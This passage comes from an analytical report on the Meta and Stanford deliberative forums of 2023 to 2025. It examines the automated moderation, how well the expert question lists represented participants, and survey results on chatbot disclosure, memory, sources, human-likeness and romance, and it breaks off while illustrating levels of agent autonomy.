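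The organizers' public summary was more favorable. In Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, Grönlund says the setting does not seem to have significantly affected participants' experience, and Herne adds that automated moderation is considerably cheaper. The study is not fully independent of the platform's makers, as Siu is also listed as an author of an earlier abstract by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, *Good deliberation regardless of mode?* The abstract predicted that the settings would not differ in changes of opinion or knowledge. To confirm this, the researchers need to show that any difference is too small to matter, which a lack of significant differences does not establish. The difference on fuel prices looks large enough to matter.

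Gelauff and colleagues report that a randomized study in Nepal mostly confirmed the Finnish findings under harder technical conditions. In the 2025 study, 268 people discussed agricultural policy on an audio-only version of the platform. Together, the studies support using the automated moderator where a forum would otherwise be too expensive to hold, but not treating it as equivalent to a good human moderator.

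### Questions for the experts

To prepare for the plenary session, participants rank their group's proposed questions by importance. Higher rankings earn a question more points, and the group edits the highest-scoring questions first in case time runs out. A question's author can revise it after hearing suggestions. The group then picks two questions in separate votes so that people can avoid choosing two that overlap. A group worried about always-on glasses might ask how a bystander could tell that the glasses were recording.

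The experts cannot answer every group's questions, so in the 2023 and 2024 forums a human moderator chose the final list. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) used a test from voting theory to examine how well these lists represented what participants had asked. If a panel answers 11 of 293 proposed questions, there is one place for about every 27 proposals, so any group of 27 people with similar concerns should find at least one question on the list that reflects those concerns.

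To score a list, the researchers look for the largest group of people who would all have been better served by some other proposed question. They divide its size by the number of people entitled to a place, which is 27 in this example. A score above 1 generally means that the list has failed. The four panels in the chatbot forum of 2023 and the agent forum of 2024 scored as follows:

| Panel | Questions proposed | Questions asked | Human moderator's list | Random list (average) | AI-written list (average) | Best list of participants' own questions |
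|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 293 | 11 | 2.23 | 1.27 | 1.05 | 0.26 |
| 2023, second | 272 | 9 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 0.27 |
| 2024, first | 164 | 8 | 1.27 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| 2024, second | 175 | 10 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 0.29 |

The first list of 2023 did much worse than a random draw. Judging by its score, another question would have better served about 60 people with similar concerns, more than twice the number entitled to a place on the list. Two of the four lists failed the test, as did four of the eight that De and colleagues examined from a forum on American democracy. An algorithm that picked from participants' own questions produced the most representative lists for the company forums, though it can be too slow for a live event. AI-written summary questions are quicker to produce, and Stanford added a tool that generates them to its platform in April 2025.

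De and colleagues, two of whom work at Meta, inferred which questions participants would have preferred from how similar the wording of each question was to the person's own, rather than asking them. A representative list isn't necessarily the most useful one, since a question that occurred to only one person may expose a problem everyone else missed. Still, leaving out a concern shared by 60 people needs some justification, and a human moderator working quickly through hundreds of questions may not notice the omission.

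### What the experts are for, and how a panel could tilt a result

The experts answer questions that the briefing leaves open. They can also correct mistakes made in the small groups, which the automated moderator does not do. Because the experts disagree, participants can hear how each side responds to the other's arguments.

A panel can still bias the result. One expert may be more persuasive than the rest, or experts who disagree on a proposal may share an assumption that nobody on the panel questions. For example, one expert could support always-on glasses and another oppose them, while both assume that most people will soon wear AI glasses.

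The advisory committee for the company forums vets the briefing materials and also provides many of the experts. Its members know the materials well, but if they missed a gap in the materials, they may not mention it in the plenary session either. The Finnish forum had a similar overlap, with six of its eight reviewers among the nine experts who answered questions. Its organizers chose one neutral expert, one supporter and one opponent for each of the two drug initiatives, but participants still said that the perspective of people who use drugs was missing. Jäske lists finding a sufficiently varied group of experts among the difficulties.

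In 2023, one international panel of experts answered questions for all four countries, so a persuasive expert could have moved opinion in all of them. Agreement between the countries is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it would have been with separate panels.

Organizers could measure a panel's influence by assigning participants at random to different panels. Gelauff and colleagues point out that an online platform makes it easier to repeat a deliberation while changing only the experts or the reading materials. Organizers of a forum with several hundred participants could make this comparison in one weekend.

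### The final ratings and participants' verdict

In the second survey, always-on glasses lost ground in both countries, with the average rating falling from 3.1 to 2.4 in the United States and from 5.7 to 4.4 in India. The changes look different when broken down by answer:

| | United States, before | United States, after | India, before | India, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose | 54.7% | 72.7% | 30.1% | 51.8% |
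| In the middle | 13.8% | 7.4% | 14.4% | 8.8% |
| Support | 18.2% | 16.0% | 52.5% | 39.4% |
| Don't know or no answer | 13.3% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% |

Opposition rose by about 20 percentage points in each country. In the United States, support barely changed, and most of the increase was matched by a fall in the share of people who were undecided or in the middle. In India, most of the increase was matched by a fall in support. (The text of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report on India gives final support as 29.4 percent, but only the 39.4 percent in its table is consistent with the percentages for the other answers.) These are net changes, so some individuals may have moved the other way.

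Participants also evaluate the forum itself. In 2023, the average ratings were 8 out of 10 or higher in all four countries. In the American half of the 2025 forum on wearables, 87 percent found the event valuable, and over 90 percent agreed that the platform gave everyone the opportunity to participate. Most said the platform tried to make sure the group considered opposing arguments.

High ratings like these are encouraging but not very informative. People who dropped out early probably did not fill in the final survey, and those who stayed may have enjoyed the conversation even if the briefing was unbalanced. In Finland, overall satisfaction was above 90 percent even though ratings of specific aspects differed significantly between types of moderator.

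Among the American participants, 20 percent, or about 64 people, agreed that the platform "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions". The prompts can't have given them this impression, because the platform was not displaying any at the time. They may have been reacting to the arguments on the screen, the videos or the way the software moved them through the agenda. Follow-up interviews with some of them would help the organizers find out which.

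## Survey results on chatbots: Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, 2023

The 2023 proposals covered what a chatbot should tell its users, what it should know about them, where it should get its information and how human it should seem. Chang and colleagues count 38 proposals, but their results tables contain 37 questions. Participants rated most of these from 0 to 10 or said they didn't know. The tables below give the percentage in favor before and after the weekend. "In favor" seems to mean any rating above 5, so a 6 counts the same as a 10.

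The figures record opinion in October 2023, when chatbots were new to most people. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's page announcing the event, *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*, described the technology as "a relatively new type of AI". Most participants had tried a chatbot, but the majority used one for less than an hour a day. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) reused many of the questions in an experiment on how chatbots influence opinion. They warn that attitudes to AI may change quickly and expect many of their questions to need new polls soon.

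### Telling users that they are talking to a chatbot

On disclosure, participants picked one answer from a list instead of rating each option:

| How often should a chatbot tell users that it is a bot? | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With every answer | 28 → 27 | 20 → 12 | 22 → 6 | 34 → 19 |
| Periodically | 19 → 22 | 27 → 35 | 29 → 43 | 27 → 37 |
| Once, when the user registers | 37 → 43 | 47 → 49 | 39 → 45 | 30 → 39 |
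| Never, as users should assume it | 12 → 4 | 4 → 3 | 5 → 5 | 6 → 3 |

No frequency won a majority in any country, partly because people who wanted some notice split their votes among three of the four answers. After deliberating, more than 90 percent of participants in every country wanted some notice, but they disagreed mainly about whether one was enough. The top two rows combined show that 47 to 56 percent wanted repeated notices after deliberating, with the highest share in the United States.

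American support for a notice with every answer fell from 33.6 to 19 percent, and Spanish support fell further. Most of the lost support shifted to less frequent reminders. The share of Americans who wanted repeated notices of either kind fell by only 5 points, and in Spain it hardly changed.

Chang and colleagues' tables of average ratings also include this question, with averages of around 2.4. The averages from before the forum match exactly if the four answers are numbered 1 to 4 and "don't know" counts as 5. The averages therefore don't measure support, and they don't show that participants strongly opposed telling users anything, as 2.4 would suggest on a scale of 0 to 10.

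### Memory and personal data

| Chatbots should... | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use past conversations, even without informing the user | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| use past conversations if they inform the user | 78 → 78 | 77 → 74 | 73 → 84 | 67 → 75 |
| do so if the user can also see and delete the history | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
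| use other data, such as online activity, to personalize | 70 → 65 | 33 → 32 | 57 → 59 | 47 → 43 |
| use such data with the user's permission | 84 → 83 | 59 → 58 | 72 → 80 | 68 → 71 |
| prioritize standard answers that don't rely on user data | 51 → 61 | 49 → 57 | 53 → 57 | 59 → 65 |

After deliberating, 25 to 38 percent of participants accepted a chatbot's use of past conversations if the user was not informed, and 78 to 88 percent accepted it if the user was informed and could see and delete the history. Informing the user accounted for nearly all of the difference. The right to see and delete the history added only 3 to 7 points, perhaps because few participants still objected.

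It is less clear what participants thought "informing" meant. A note in the survey, which Hewitt and colleagues reprint, defined it as "somehow reminding or notifying" users that the chatbot "has been designed in a particular way". A pop-up before the first conversation would fit this definition, and a line in a settings menu might too. The definition does not give users a right to refuse. Chang and colleagues often describe results like these as support for "user consent", but only the proposal on online activity mentioned permission.

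Meta's 2024 summary, *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, calls the result on past conversations "an overwhelming consensus". This is accurate for Spain, but about a quarter of Germans and Americans did not support the proposal. The summary also says that agreement rose through the deliberations. When a notice was the only safeguard, however, agreement rose in Spain and the United States but was flat or slightly down in Brazil and Germany.

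The countries disagreed most about letting chatbots use online activity. When the question did not mention permission, Brazilians were twice as likely as Germans to allow it, a 33-point gap that was the widest between any two countries on any question. Deliberation barely changed the German figures, whether or not the question mentioned permission.

Most participants in every country also wanted chatbots to prioritize standard answers that use no personal data. Many must have supported both this and personalization with permission. In Brazil, the two shares add up to 144 percent, so at least 44 percent of participants favored both. These people may have wanted standard answers by default and personalization on request, as Chang and colleagues interpret the result, but participants never rated that combination.

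### Sources, viewpoints and human rights

Participants then considered where chatbots should get their facts and whose views they should present when a topic involves tradeoffs:

| Chatbots should... | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cite only peer-reviewed science or major press outlets | 61 → 68 | 81 → 84 | 67 → 71 | 57 → 65 |
| rely mainly on global authorities, such as the World Health Organization | 78 → 77 | 81 → 84 | 78 → 83 | 62 → 65 |
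| rely mainly on the user's national organizations | 67 → 69 | 42 → 51 | 54 → 61 | 48 → 59 |
| cite local media and national guidance, even against their maker's values | 67 → 62 | 68 → 71 | 69 → 75 | 58 → 64 |
| present international organizations' views, even if local views conflict | 70 → 62 | 65 → 63 | 47 → 55 | 52 → 55 |
| present national organizations' views, whatever their human rights record | 54 → 44 | 28 → 30 | 35 → 34 | 35 → 39 |
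| present national organizations' views, unless these conflict with human rights or marginalize groups | 53 → 61 | 58 → 70 | 60 → 68 | 51 → 62 |
| present local organizations' views, whatever their human rights record | 46 → 46 | 25 → 27 | 33 → 29 | 33 → 41 |
| present local organizations' views, with the same exception | 58 → 57 | 57 → 68 | 55 → 64 | 50 → 63 |
| present views from the country where they were created | 72 → 77 | 41 → 51 | 39 → 48 | 45 → 58 |

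Majorities in all four countries would let chatbots draw on the views of national or local bodies, unless those views conflict with human rights or marginalize some groups. Without that exception, neither kind of body had majority support in any country by the end of the deliberations. Chang and colleagues conclude that respect for human rights mattered more to participants than whether a view was local, national or international.

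Before the forum, 54 percent of Brazilians supported using national organizations' views without the human rights exception, and 53 percent supported it with the exception. Afterward, the figures were 44 and 61 percent. The Brazilians may not have noticed the difference between the two proposals, or may not have thought it important, until they discussed it.

The results are much less useful to a chatbot's designers when respectable sources disagree. A chatbot can't rely mainly on both the World Health Organization and a national health ministry that contradicts it. Yet in every country, a majority favored global authorities as the main source, and a majority also favored national organizations. In Brazil, at least 46 percent of participants must have supported both. Participants rated each proposal separately and never had to rank them.

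The Behavioural Insights Team, which analyzed a sample of the discussions, describes Brazil as an outlier whose participants stressed local perspectives. The ratings only partly support this. Brazilians were the most willing to use local organizations regardless of their human rights record, but the least supportive of using them with a human rights exception. They were also by far the most supportive of using views from the country where a chatbot was created. For most chatbots Brazilians used in 2023, that would have been the United States, which seems inconsistent with a strong preference for local views. Some participants may have misread the proposal, because "they" in "the country in which they were created" could also refer to the tradeoffs.

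### Offensive answers and staying on topic

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default | 66 → 73 | 61 → 66 | 68 → 66 | 63 → 67 |
| Chatbots for information should prefer consistent answers to edgy ones | 71 → 76 | 63 → 75 | 70 → 75 | 71 → 76 |
| Chatbots for amusement should prefer edgy answers to inoffensive ones | 52 → 49 | 42 → 48 | 49 → 56 | 44 → 49 |
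| Users should control how predictable a chatbot is | 68 → 69 | 59 → 70 | 66 → 72 | 67 → 75 |
| A chatbot with an entertaining character may give answers that offend some people | 52 → 46 | 38 → 45 | 43 → 49 | 45 → 53 |
| An assistant may do so | 45 → 37 | 33 → 33 | 38 → 41 | 42 → 38 |
| Any chatbot may do so if users are informed | 56 → 50 | 41 → 42 | 48 → 51 | 45 → 51 |
| An entertaining chatbot should not answer questions on other subjects | 42 → 48 | 41 → 49 | 41 → 56 | 43 → 58 |
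| A chatbot built for a task should not answer questions outside it | 50 → 52 | 53 → 59 | 52 → 62 | 61 → 68 |

In every country, about two-thirds or more of participants wanted chatbots to be inoffensive by default. Participants were more tolerant of offensiveness from chatbots acting as entertainers than from assistants, but they were almost evenly split on entertainers. The sampling error was about 5 points, so a result of 51 percent is not a reliable majority.

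Participants were more willing to let any chatbot offend if users were informed than to let assistants offend, even though the first proposal also covers assistants. This is probably because the broader proposal included informing users. About 50 percent of Brazilian participants approved the broader proposal and 37 percent the narrower one. The gaps in the other countries were 9 to 12 points.

German men were about 20 points more supportive of offensive chatbots than German women, and deliberation barely narrowed the gap. In Brazil, participants aged 45 to 54 withdrew support during the weekend and joined the over-55s, who had been the most opposed from the start.

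The weekend also made Spaniards and Americans more willing to limit chatbots to their main purpose. Support for keeping entertainment chatbots off other subjects rose by about 15 points in both countries. These two proposals are probably more dated than most, because they depend on a chatbot having one main purpose, and a general assistant has no obvious limit on its subjects.

### Human-like chatbots

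| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer human-like chatbots (general question) | 48 → 48 | 42 → 40 | 38 → 54 | 39 → 43 |
| Make chatbots as human-like as possible, even without informing the user | 27 → 24 | 17 → 15 | 18 → 19 | 23 → 19 |
| Make chatbots as human-like as possible if the user is informed | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
| Let chatbots respond to emotional cues if the user is informed | 64 → 68 | 67 → 76 | 58 → 69 | 55 → 61 |
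| Let chatbots use conversational tactics to draw out users' deepest feelings if the user is informed | 64 → 71 | 56 → 56 | 58 → 66 | 57 → 56 |

On the general question, participants placed themselves on a scale between "never" human-like and as human-like "as possible". Spanish support for the human-like side rose by 16 points, the largest rise on any question in the forum. Spain went from the least favorable country to the most favorable, and the only one with a majority. (Meta's summary says views changed "by as much as 20.5%", but that number matches Germans' improvement on a factual question.)

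Chang and colleagues write that 16 percent of Spanish participants changed their minds, but this is a net figure, so the number who changed could be much higher. The share on the opposing side fell by 8 points, the undecided by 6 and those in the middle by 2. The briefing and the experts were the same in every country, so opinion probably shifted only in Spain because of something in the Spanish discussions or in how Spaniards received the material.

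The wording of the question also made a large difference. Only 40 percent of Germans leaned toward human-like chatbots when asked the general question, but 58 percent supported a proposal to make them *as human-like as possible* if users were informed. The proposal is more extreme, but it includes a safeguard.

The two proposals on emotion also described a benefit, that the chatbot would do these things "to offer the greatest potential support". A proposal that a chatbot may use conversational tactics to keep people talking might have received much lower ratings, although the software could behave similarly. Chang and colleagues report in their conclusion that participants had mixed opinions about AI in mental health support, a description that fits these ratings less well than one would expect.

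### Romance

Democracy Technologies watched one small group discuss whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with chatbots. The first speaker had no objection as long as users were informed, and mentioned *Her*, a film about a lonely man who falls in love with a voice assistant. Another participant found the idea creepy, but on reflection thought it might be less harmful than prostitution.

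Participants rated three proposals on the subject:

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship only: developers should train chatbots to limit conversations to "friendly companionship only, not romantic relationships" | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |
| Informed romance: if informed, users should be able to use chatbots "in any way they like, including romantic relationships" | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |
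| Any legal use: informed or not, users may interact with chatbots "in any way they desire within legal bounds" | 65 → 64 | 50 → 47 | 50 → 48 | 46 → 42 |

Over 70 percent of participants in every country wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship, and about 37 percent accepted romantic use by informed users. Yet 42 to 64 percent accepted every legal use, even by users who were not informed. Romantic conversation between an adult and a chatbot is legal, so anyone who accepts every legal use should also accept romantic use. In Brazil, at least 26 percent of participants accepted every legal use but did not accept romantic use.

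The overlap with the companionship proposal is even larger. At least 42 percent of Brazilians, about a quarter of Germans and Spaniards, and 15 percent of Americans must have wanted both for developers to rule out romance and for users to be free to do anything legal.

The most likely explanation is that naming romance made people think of it. "Any way they desire within legal bounds" sounds like a statement about freedom, and a participant could agree without imagining what others might desire. The phrase "within legal bounds" is also reassuring, whereas the informed romance proposal set no legal limit. The proposals also differ in whether users are informed, so the survey can't show how much each difference mattered.

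Some participants may have had a consistent position, because the companionship proposal is about what developers build, while the other two are about what users may do. Someone could want mainstream chatbots to decline romance without wanting to forbid people from seeking it elsewhere. But the proposals refer only to "AI chatbots", so the results can't show how many participants had this distinction in mind.

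None of the three proposals mentions age. US senator Edward Markey (2025) later protested to Meta about internal standards, reported by Reuters, that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. The companionship proposal would rule out all romantic conversations, including these, but participants did not rate a separate rule for minors.

Quoting any one of these results alone would therefore be misleading. An advocate of strict limits could cite the 78 percent of Brazilians who wanted companionship only, while an advocate of user freedom could cite the 64 percent who accepted any legal use. The informed romance proposal is probably the best guide to what people thought about romance itself, because it mentions romance explicitly and is about what users may do. More people opposed it than supported it in every country, by 6 points in the United States and 13 in Germany.

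Support for informed romance differed by up to 12 points across the four countries at the start, but by only about a point at the end. Most of the convergence came from Germany, where support rose by 11.5 points and opposition stayed at about 50 percent. The share of Germans who were undecided or in the middle fell by a matching amount.

The ratings don't support the Behavioural Insights Team's impression that participants in Spain and Brazil were especially opposed to romance with chatbots. The team based that impression on what people said in a sample of discussion rooms, where those with strong objections may have spoken more.

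Differences within countries were larger. Before deliberating, Americans under 45 were 20 to 40 points more favorable than older Americans to a group of proposals that included informed romance. American men remained about 20 points more favorable than women. In Spain, a similar gap between men and women narrowed from 19 points to 12 as women became more favorable.

Chang and colleagues put two further proposals, on using chatbots to "enable" relationships with other people, under a heading about romantic relationships. The proposals themselves did not mention romance, so participants could equally have been thinking of a message to a colleague. Between 52 and 62 percent were in favor if the other person knew about the AI's help, and 18 to 29 percent if the other person did not.

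### Do people want safeguards, or do they just prefer the safer wording?

Six pairs of proposals differ mainly in a safeguard: a notice, permission or an exception for human rights. Subtracting support for the version without the safeguard from support for the version with it gives a rough measure of its effect, in percentage points:

| Subject and safeguard | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
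|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past conversations: user is informed | 36 → 47 | 43 → 50 | 28 → 47 | 24 → 41 |
| Human-like design: user is informed | 26 → 40 | 36 → 43 | 28 → 43 | 24 → 33 |
| Help with human relationships: other person knows | 21 → 28 | 43 → 43 | 37 → 36 | 25 → 26 |
| Online activity: user gives permission | 14 → 18 | 26 → 26 | 15 → 21 | 21 → 27 |
| National organizations: human rights exception | 0 → 18 | 29 → 40 | 25 → 34 | 16 → 24 |
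| Local organizations: human rights exception | 13 → 11 | 32 → 41 | 21 → 35 | 18 → 23 |

After deliberation, in 22 of the 24 cases, a minority of people supported the version without the safeguard and a majority supported the version with it, though a few of these majorities were narrow. In the other two cases, on online activity in Brazil and Spain, most people supported even the version without the safeguard.

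A skeptic could say that the proposals made this result almost inevitable because the safeguards had no drawbacks. In the proposals, a chatbot that informs users is just as useful as one that doesn't, so even someone who cares very little about notices has a reason to prefer the version with one. Rating similar proposals side by side also draws attention to the difference.

The phrase "even if the user is not informed" may have lowered support, because it presents the missing notice as a fault. The proposal on online activity simply didn't mention permission. Adding permission there raised support by 18 to 27 points, while informing users about the use of past conversations raised it by 41 to 50. Permission is the stronger protection, so it should have had the larger effect if only the safeguard mattered. However, the two proposals aren't fully comparable, since people may object to the use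 of their online activity whether or not they can refuse.

Wording can't be the whole explanation, though. Even with the condition "if users are informed", offensive chatbots did not get clear majority support, and support for romance fell well short of a majority. Participants evidently paid attention to what they were approving. They also opposed the versions without safeguards, rather than just liking them less. Between 64 and 79 percent were against making chatbots as human-like as possible without informing users.

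The gaps also grew during the weekend in 21 of the 24 cases, though sometimes only slightly. If people had been reacting to a pleasant phrase, one might expect the effect to weaken once they had heard the arguments. But some of the growth may have other causes, because the gap in average ratings on past conversations grew almost as much in the German control group.

Participants probably had a fairly stable objection to chatbots that hide things from users or take data without asking. How much they would give up to prevent this is unknown. Disclosure was the only subject on which more protection had an obvious drawback, since a notice with every answer would be tiresome. Support for maximum disclosure fell in all four countries, though only slightly in Brazil.

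Organizers could find out more by giving randomly chosen halves of the sample different wordings. They could also mention a drawback in the proposal, for instance that chatbots should forget past conversations unless the user opts in, even if this makes their answers worse.

### Opinions that did not change

Many of the figures above hardly changed. In Brazil, support for using past conversations if users are informed was 78 percent before and after the forum. American support for romance with chatbots if users are informed was 37 percent both times. A company that reads only about the shifts would miss most of what participants concluded. Brazil's 78 percent is more informative after the forum than before it because participants had by then been given reasons to oppose the proposal.

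An unchanged figure doesn't necessarily mean that people discussed a proposal and kept their views. Groups had so little time for each proposal that some may have said almost nothing about a given one. Individual changes of opinion in opposite directions can also cancel out.

*Beyond Polarization* measures this second possibility by checking, for every pair of participants, whether the one who was more favorable before deliberation was still more favorable afterward. On 41 of 44 questions, the order changed more among participants than among controls, who took the survey twice without deliberating, but the effect was modest. The study's median correlations imply that about 34 percent of pairs swapped places among participants and 31 percent among controls. Most of the swaps would therefore have happened without deliberation, presumably because people answering unfamiliar questions don't give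 the same rating twice.

The share of answers with no opinion also fell, from 9.2 to 5.9 percent, so support and opposition could both rise without anyone switching sides. In Germany, support for making chatbots inoffensive by default rose from 61 to 66 percent, but opposition rose more, so the average rating fell slightly. In the United States, support for informed romance stayed the same, while opposition fell from 47 to 43 percent and the share in the middle doubled to 12 percent.

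## Survey results on AI agents: the 2024 and industry-wide forums

In October 2024, a year after the chatbot forum, Meta and Stanford asked people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey about AI agents. Users had only begun to explore agents, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), so participants probably judged them mainly from the briefing materials and their experience with chatbots.

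Meta wanted to hear from people in the Global South, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Meta also wanted to move from general principles to specific tradeoffs, such as how personal and humanlike an agent should be. The 887 participants rated 19 proposals, half the number rated in 2023.

The groups met in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from Stanford CDDRL, the research center that houses the lab. The Nigerian and South African groups therefore presumably met in English, which may have put off people who aren't comfortable debating in it. Stanford CDDRL calls the samples representative of the general population but specifically reports a match only for gender. Large majorities of participants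 had used AI before.

Meta says it helps forum participants with technology, an internet connection and childcare where they need it. This could matter a great deal in countries where many people are offline. But Meta doesn't say how many people received this help in 2024, and the help can only reach people whom a polling firm has already contacted.

### Memory

Participants considered whether an agent should remember a user's past behavior and preferences by default, ask the user once, or let the user choose what it remembers and change that choice later. They preferred the last option.

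Stanford CDDRL describes this preference without percentages, but Tsoi's conference abstract, *Comparing African Voices on AI*, gives some figures from after the deliberations. In Nigeria, 90.9 percent of participants supported letting users select and update what an agent remembers, and 82.8 percent supported memory by default, so at least 73.7 percent supported both. Support for memory by default was much lower in South Africa, at 58.1 percent, though Tsoi also reports high support there for letting users choose. With roughly 150 participants in each country, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 10 points, so the difference of almost 25 points is probably not due to chance.

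The two organizers describe participants' support for memory differently. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab writes that participants supported it "especially if transparency and user controls are in place". Meta writes in *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* that they supported it "as long as" these are in place. The lab's version fits Tsoi's figures better, because people can prefer a choice and still accept memory by default, and majorities in Nigeria and South Africa accepted it. Meta's version makes participants in at least those two countries sound more demanding than they were.

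In India, support for letting users select and update the settings rose by 17.9 percent, the largest rise there for any proposal, according to Serban. Serban does not report the starting level or the change among Indians in the control group, so it is hard to judge how much of the rise the discussions caused.

All the percentages that Tsoi gives for Nigeria lie between about 83 and 93. Nigerians may have liked nearly everything about agents, or they may have been readier than others to give high ratings, a habit that varies between countries in many surveys. Differences between proposals within one country are safer evidence than overall levels of support. Nigerians preferred user-controlled memory to memory by default by only 8 points. South Africans seem to have distinguished more sharply between proposals. Tsoi reports more than 80 percent support, apparently in both countries, for telling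 users about personalized answers and the use of their data. South African support for memory by default was over 20 points lower than that.

### Clarifying questions, suggestions and local customs

Participants wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing an answer. Meta describes this as support for "proactive prompting", a term that could cover two different behaviors. To help a user who has asked for a hotel, an agent might ask about the budget. It might also message a user unprompted to suggest a trip, which could easily become advertising.

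Some evidence suggests that participants also became more favorable toward the second behavior. Serban reports that Indian support for agents "nudging users" grew significantly. After deliberating, fewer people across the forum agreed that more proactive agents are intrusive. Neither finding shows how participants would feel about a suggestion that earns the agent's maker a commission, which is when a nudge is most likely to work against the user.

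Participants also preferred agents that adapt to a region or culture over standardized ones. Yadav reports in *Public Attitudes Toward AI in Saudi Arabia* that Saudi support for such agents grew during the forum. Hernandez Marquez reports in *Exploring AI Perceptions in Turkey* that Turkish participants showed significant support for personalized rather than standardized answers.

In 2023, by contrast, majorities in all four countries wanted chatbots to prioritize standard answers, meaning answers that don't rely on the user's own data. The two results are compatible as long as the agent doesn't have to collect personal data to work out which customs apply. An agent can follow Turkish customs, for example, without knowing anything about a particular Turkish user.

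### Human-like agents and relationships

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's key findings from the forum include support for humanlike agents that can respond to emotional cues. The country results are more mixed. In Nigeria, 88.5 percent supported this if the user knows about it, while South Africans were the least supportive. Serban describes Indians as cautious about humanlike interactions and relationships, and before the forum they were least excited about using AI for social interaction. In the 2023 forum, 61 to 76 percent of participants in each country supported emotionally responsive chatbots if the user knows about it.

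Deliberating also made participants less likely to agree that people will feel less lonely with AI. The two views are consistent, because an agent that notices a user's frustration and slows down is useful even if it doesn't relieve loneliness. But this result makes it harder to present the forum as an endorsement of AI companions, since participants became more doubtful about one of their main benefits.

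As in 2023, people were more willing to let AI help with a real relationship if the other person knew. Support for secret help fell in Saudi Arabia and fell slightly in Turkey. Disclosure matters more with agents than with chatbots, because an agent can send the message itself. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, by the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, describes this problem as a blurring of the boundary between acting for someone and acting as them. Memory settings don't help the recipient of such a message, who may not use the product.

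### Men, women and general attitudes

Accounts of the 2024 forum disagree about whether gender affected ratings. Stanford CDDRL reports that it had no significant or consistent effect across the proposals. Hernandez Marquez, however, finds that Turkish men consistently supported proposals on personalization, transparency and interaction more than Turkish women did, and Yadav reports a similar pattern in Saudi Arabia. In India, ratings differed by age but not by gender.

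These accounts may all be right. Combining five countries can hide a difference that exists in two of them, and the national samples were too small to measure it well. With about 75 men and 75 women in a country, a gap on a single proposal has to be about 16 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller gaps that nearly all point the same way could still be real. If so, they would suggest that Turkish and Saudi women are warier of agents in general, since the men were also more favorable to transparency, which protects users.

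After the forum, participants in several countries were more likely to agree that agents make people more creative and save companies time and resources. According to Meta, the share of people who said AI has had a positive impact also rose in each country after the 2023 forum.

In Turkey, the share of participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70 percent to 84 percent. Stanford CDDRL takes this as evidence that participants wanted to learn more about AI for themselves. Some may instead have realized from the briefing that tools they already used count as AI.

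### The industry-wide forum of November 2025

The second forum on agents dealt more directly with the tasks people would give them. Its 503 participants came from India and the United States, and its six sponsors were Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. Some of these companies could earn money from agents that make purchases. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, for instance, PayPal's head of AI, Prakhar Mehrotra, expressed hope that the forum would help shape "the future of agentic commerce".

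The outside reviewers who vetted the briefing materials included the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, and academics from two Indian institutions, Ashoka University and the Institute of Technology in Jodhpur. The Collective Intelligence Project vetted the materials too, although it was also advising the companies on the forum. As in the Meta forums, some reviewers then served as experts in the plenary sessions.

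The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about using them for medical and financial tasks. They were more open to the riskier tasks if agents had safeguards for privacy or user control, such as requiring the user's approval before finalizing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants supported agents for repetitive tasks and consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

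Both organizers' summaries omit percentages and the text of the proposals, so "caution" could mean that 45 percent of participants supported financial agents or that 15 percent did. Meta refers readers to a full report from Stanford, and the lab invites anyone who wants a full briefing to contact Siu.

The summaries also contain little about how the two countries differed. In the forum on AI glasses that month, Indians and Americans both turned against always-on glasses, but the Indians' average rating was still 2 points higher. A similar gap could exist in views on AI agents.

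As in 2024, participants in both countries preferred culturally tailored agents. The new finding in 2025 was that they wanted the agent to ask about their customs instead of inferring them from location or language. For example, if a user in Delhi asks an agent in Hindi to order food for a family celebration, the agent would often guess wrong, because Hindi speakers in Delhi belong to several religions with different rules about food. Asking the user would avoid this mistake, but the answer might reveal the user's religion, which again raises the question of what an agent should remember.

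The preference for tailoring itself seems fairly robust. Participants in the forum on AI wearables also preferred culturally tailored devices to standardized ones, according to a summary in *Information Technology*, a page from Stanford's institute for international studies (FSI). They also broadly supported agents that respond to emotional cues.

### An agent that pays a bill

Participants favored agents for repetitive tasks but were cautious about complex, high-risk financial ones. Paying a monthly electricity bill is a good test of these findings because it is repetitive but also involves money. Many people already let their bank pay such bills automatically, but an agent, unlike a direct debit, has to interpret the bill and decide what to do.

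Suppose a household's electricity bill is usually about $90, but this month a bill arrives for $340. The four levels of autonomy below are an illustration, not the wording of the forum's proposals:

| The agent may... | What happens to the $340 bill | When the user can step in |
|---|---|---|
| remind | The agent tells the user that a bill is due, and the user pays it. | Throughout |
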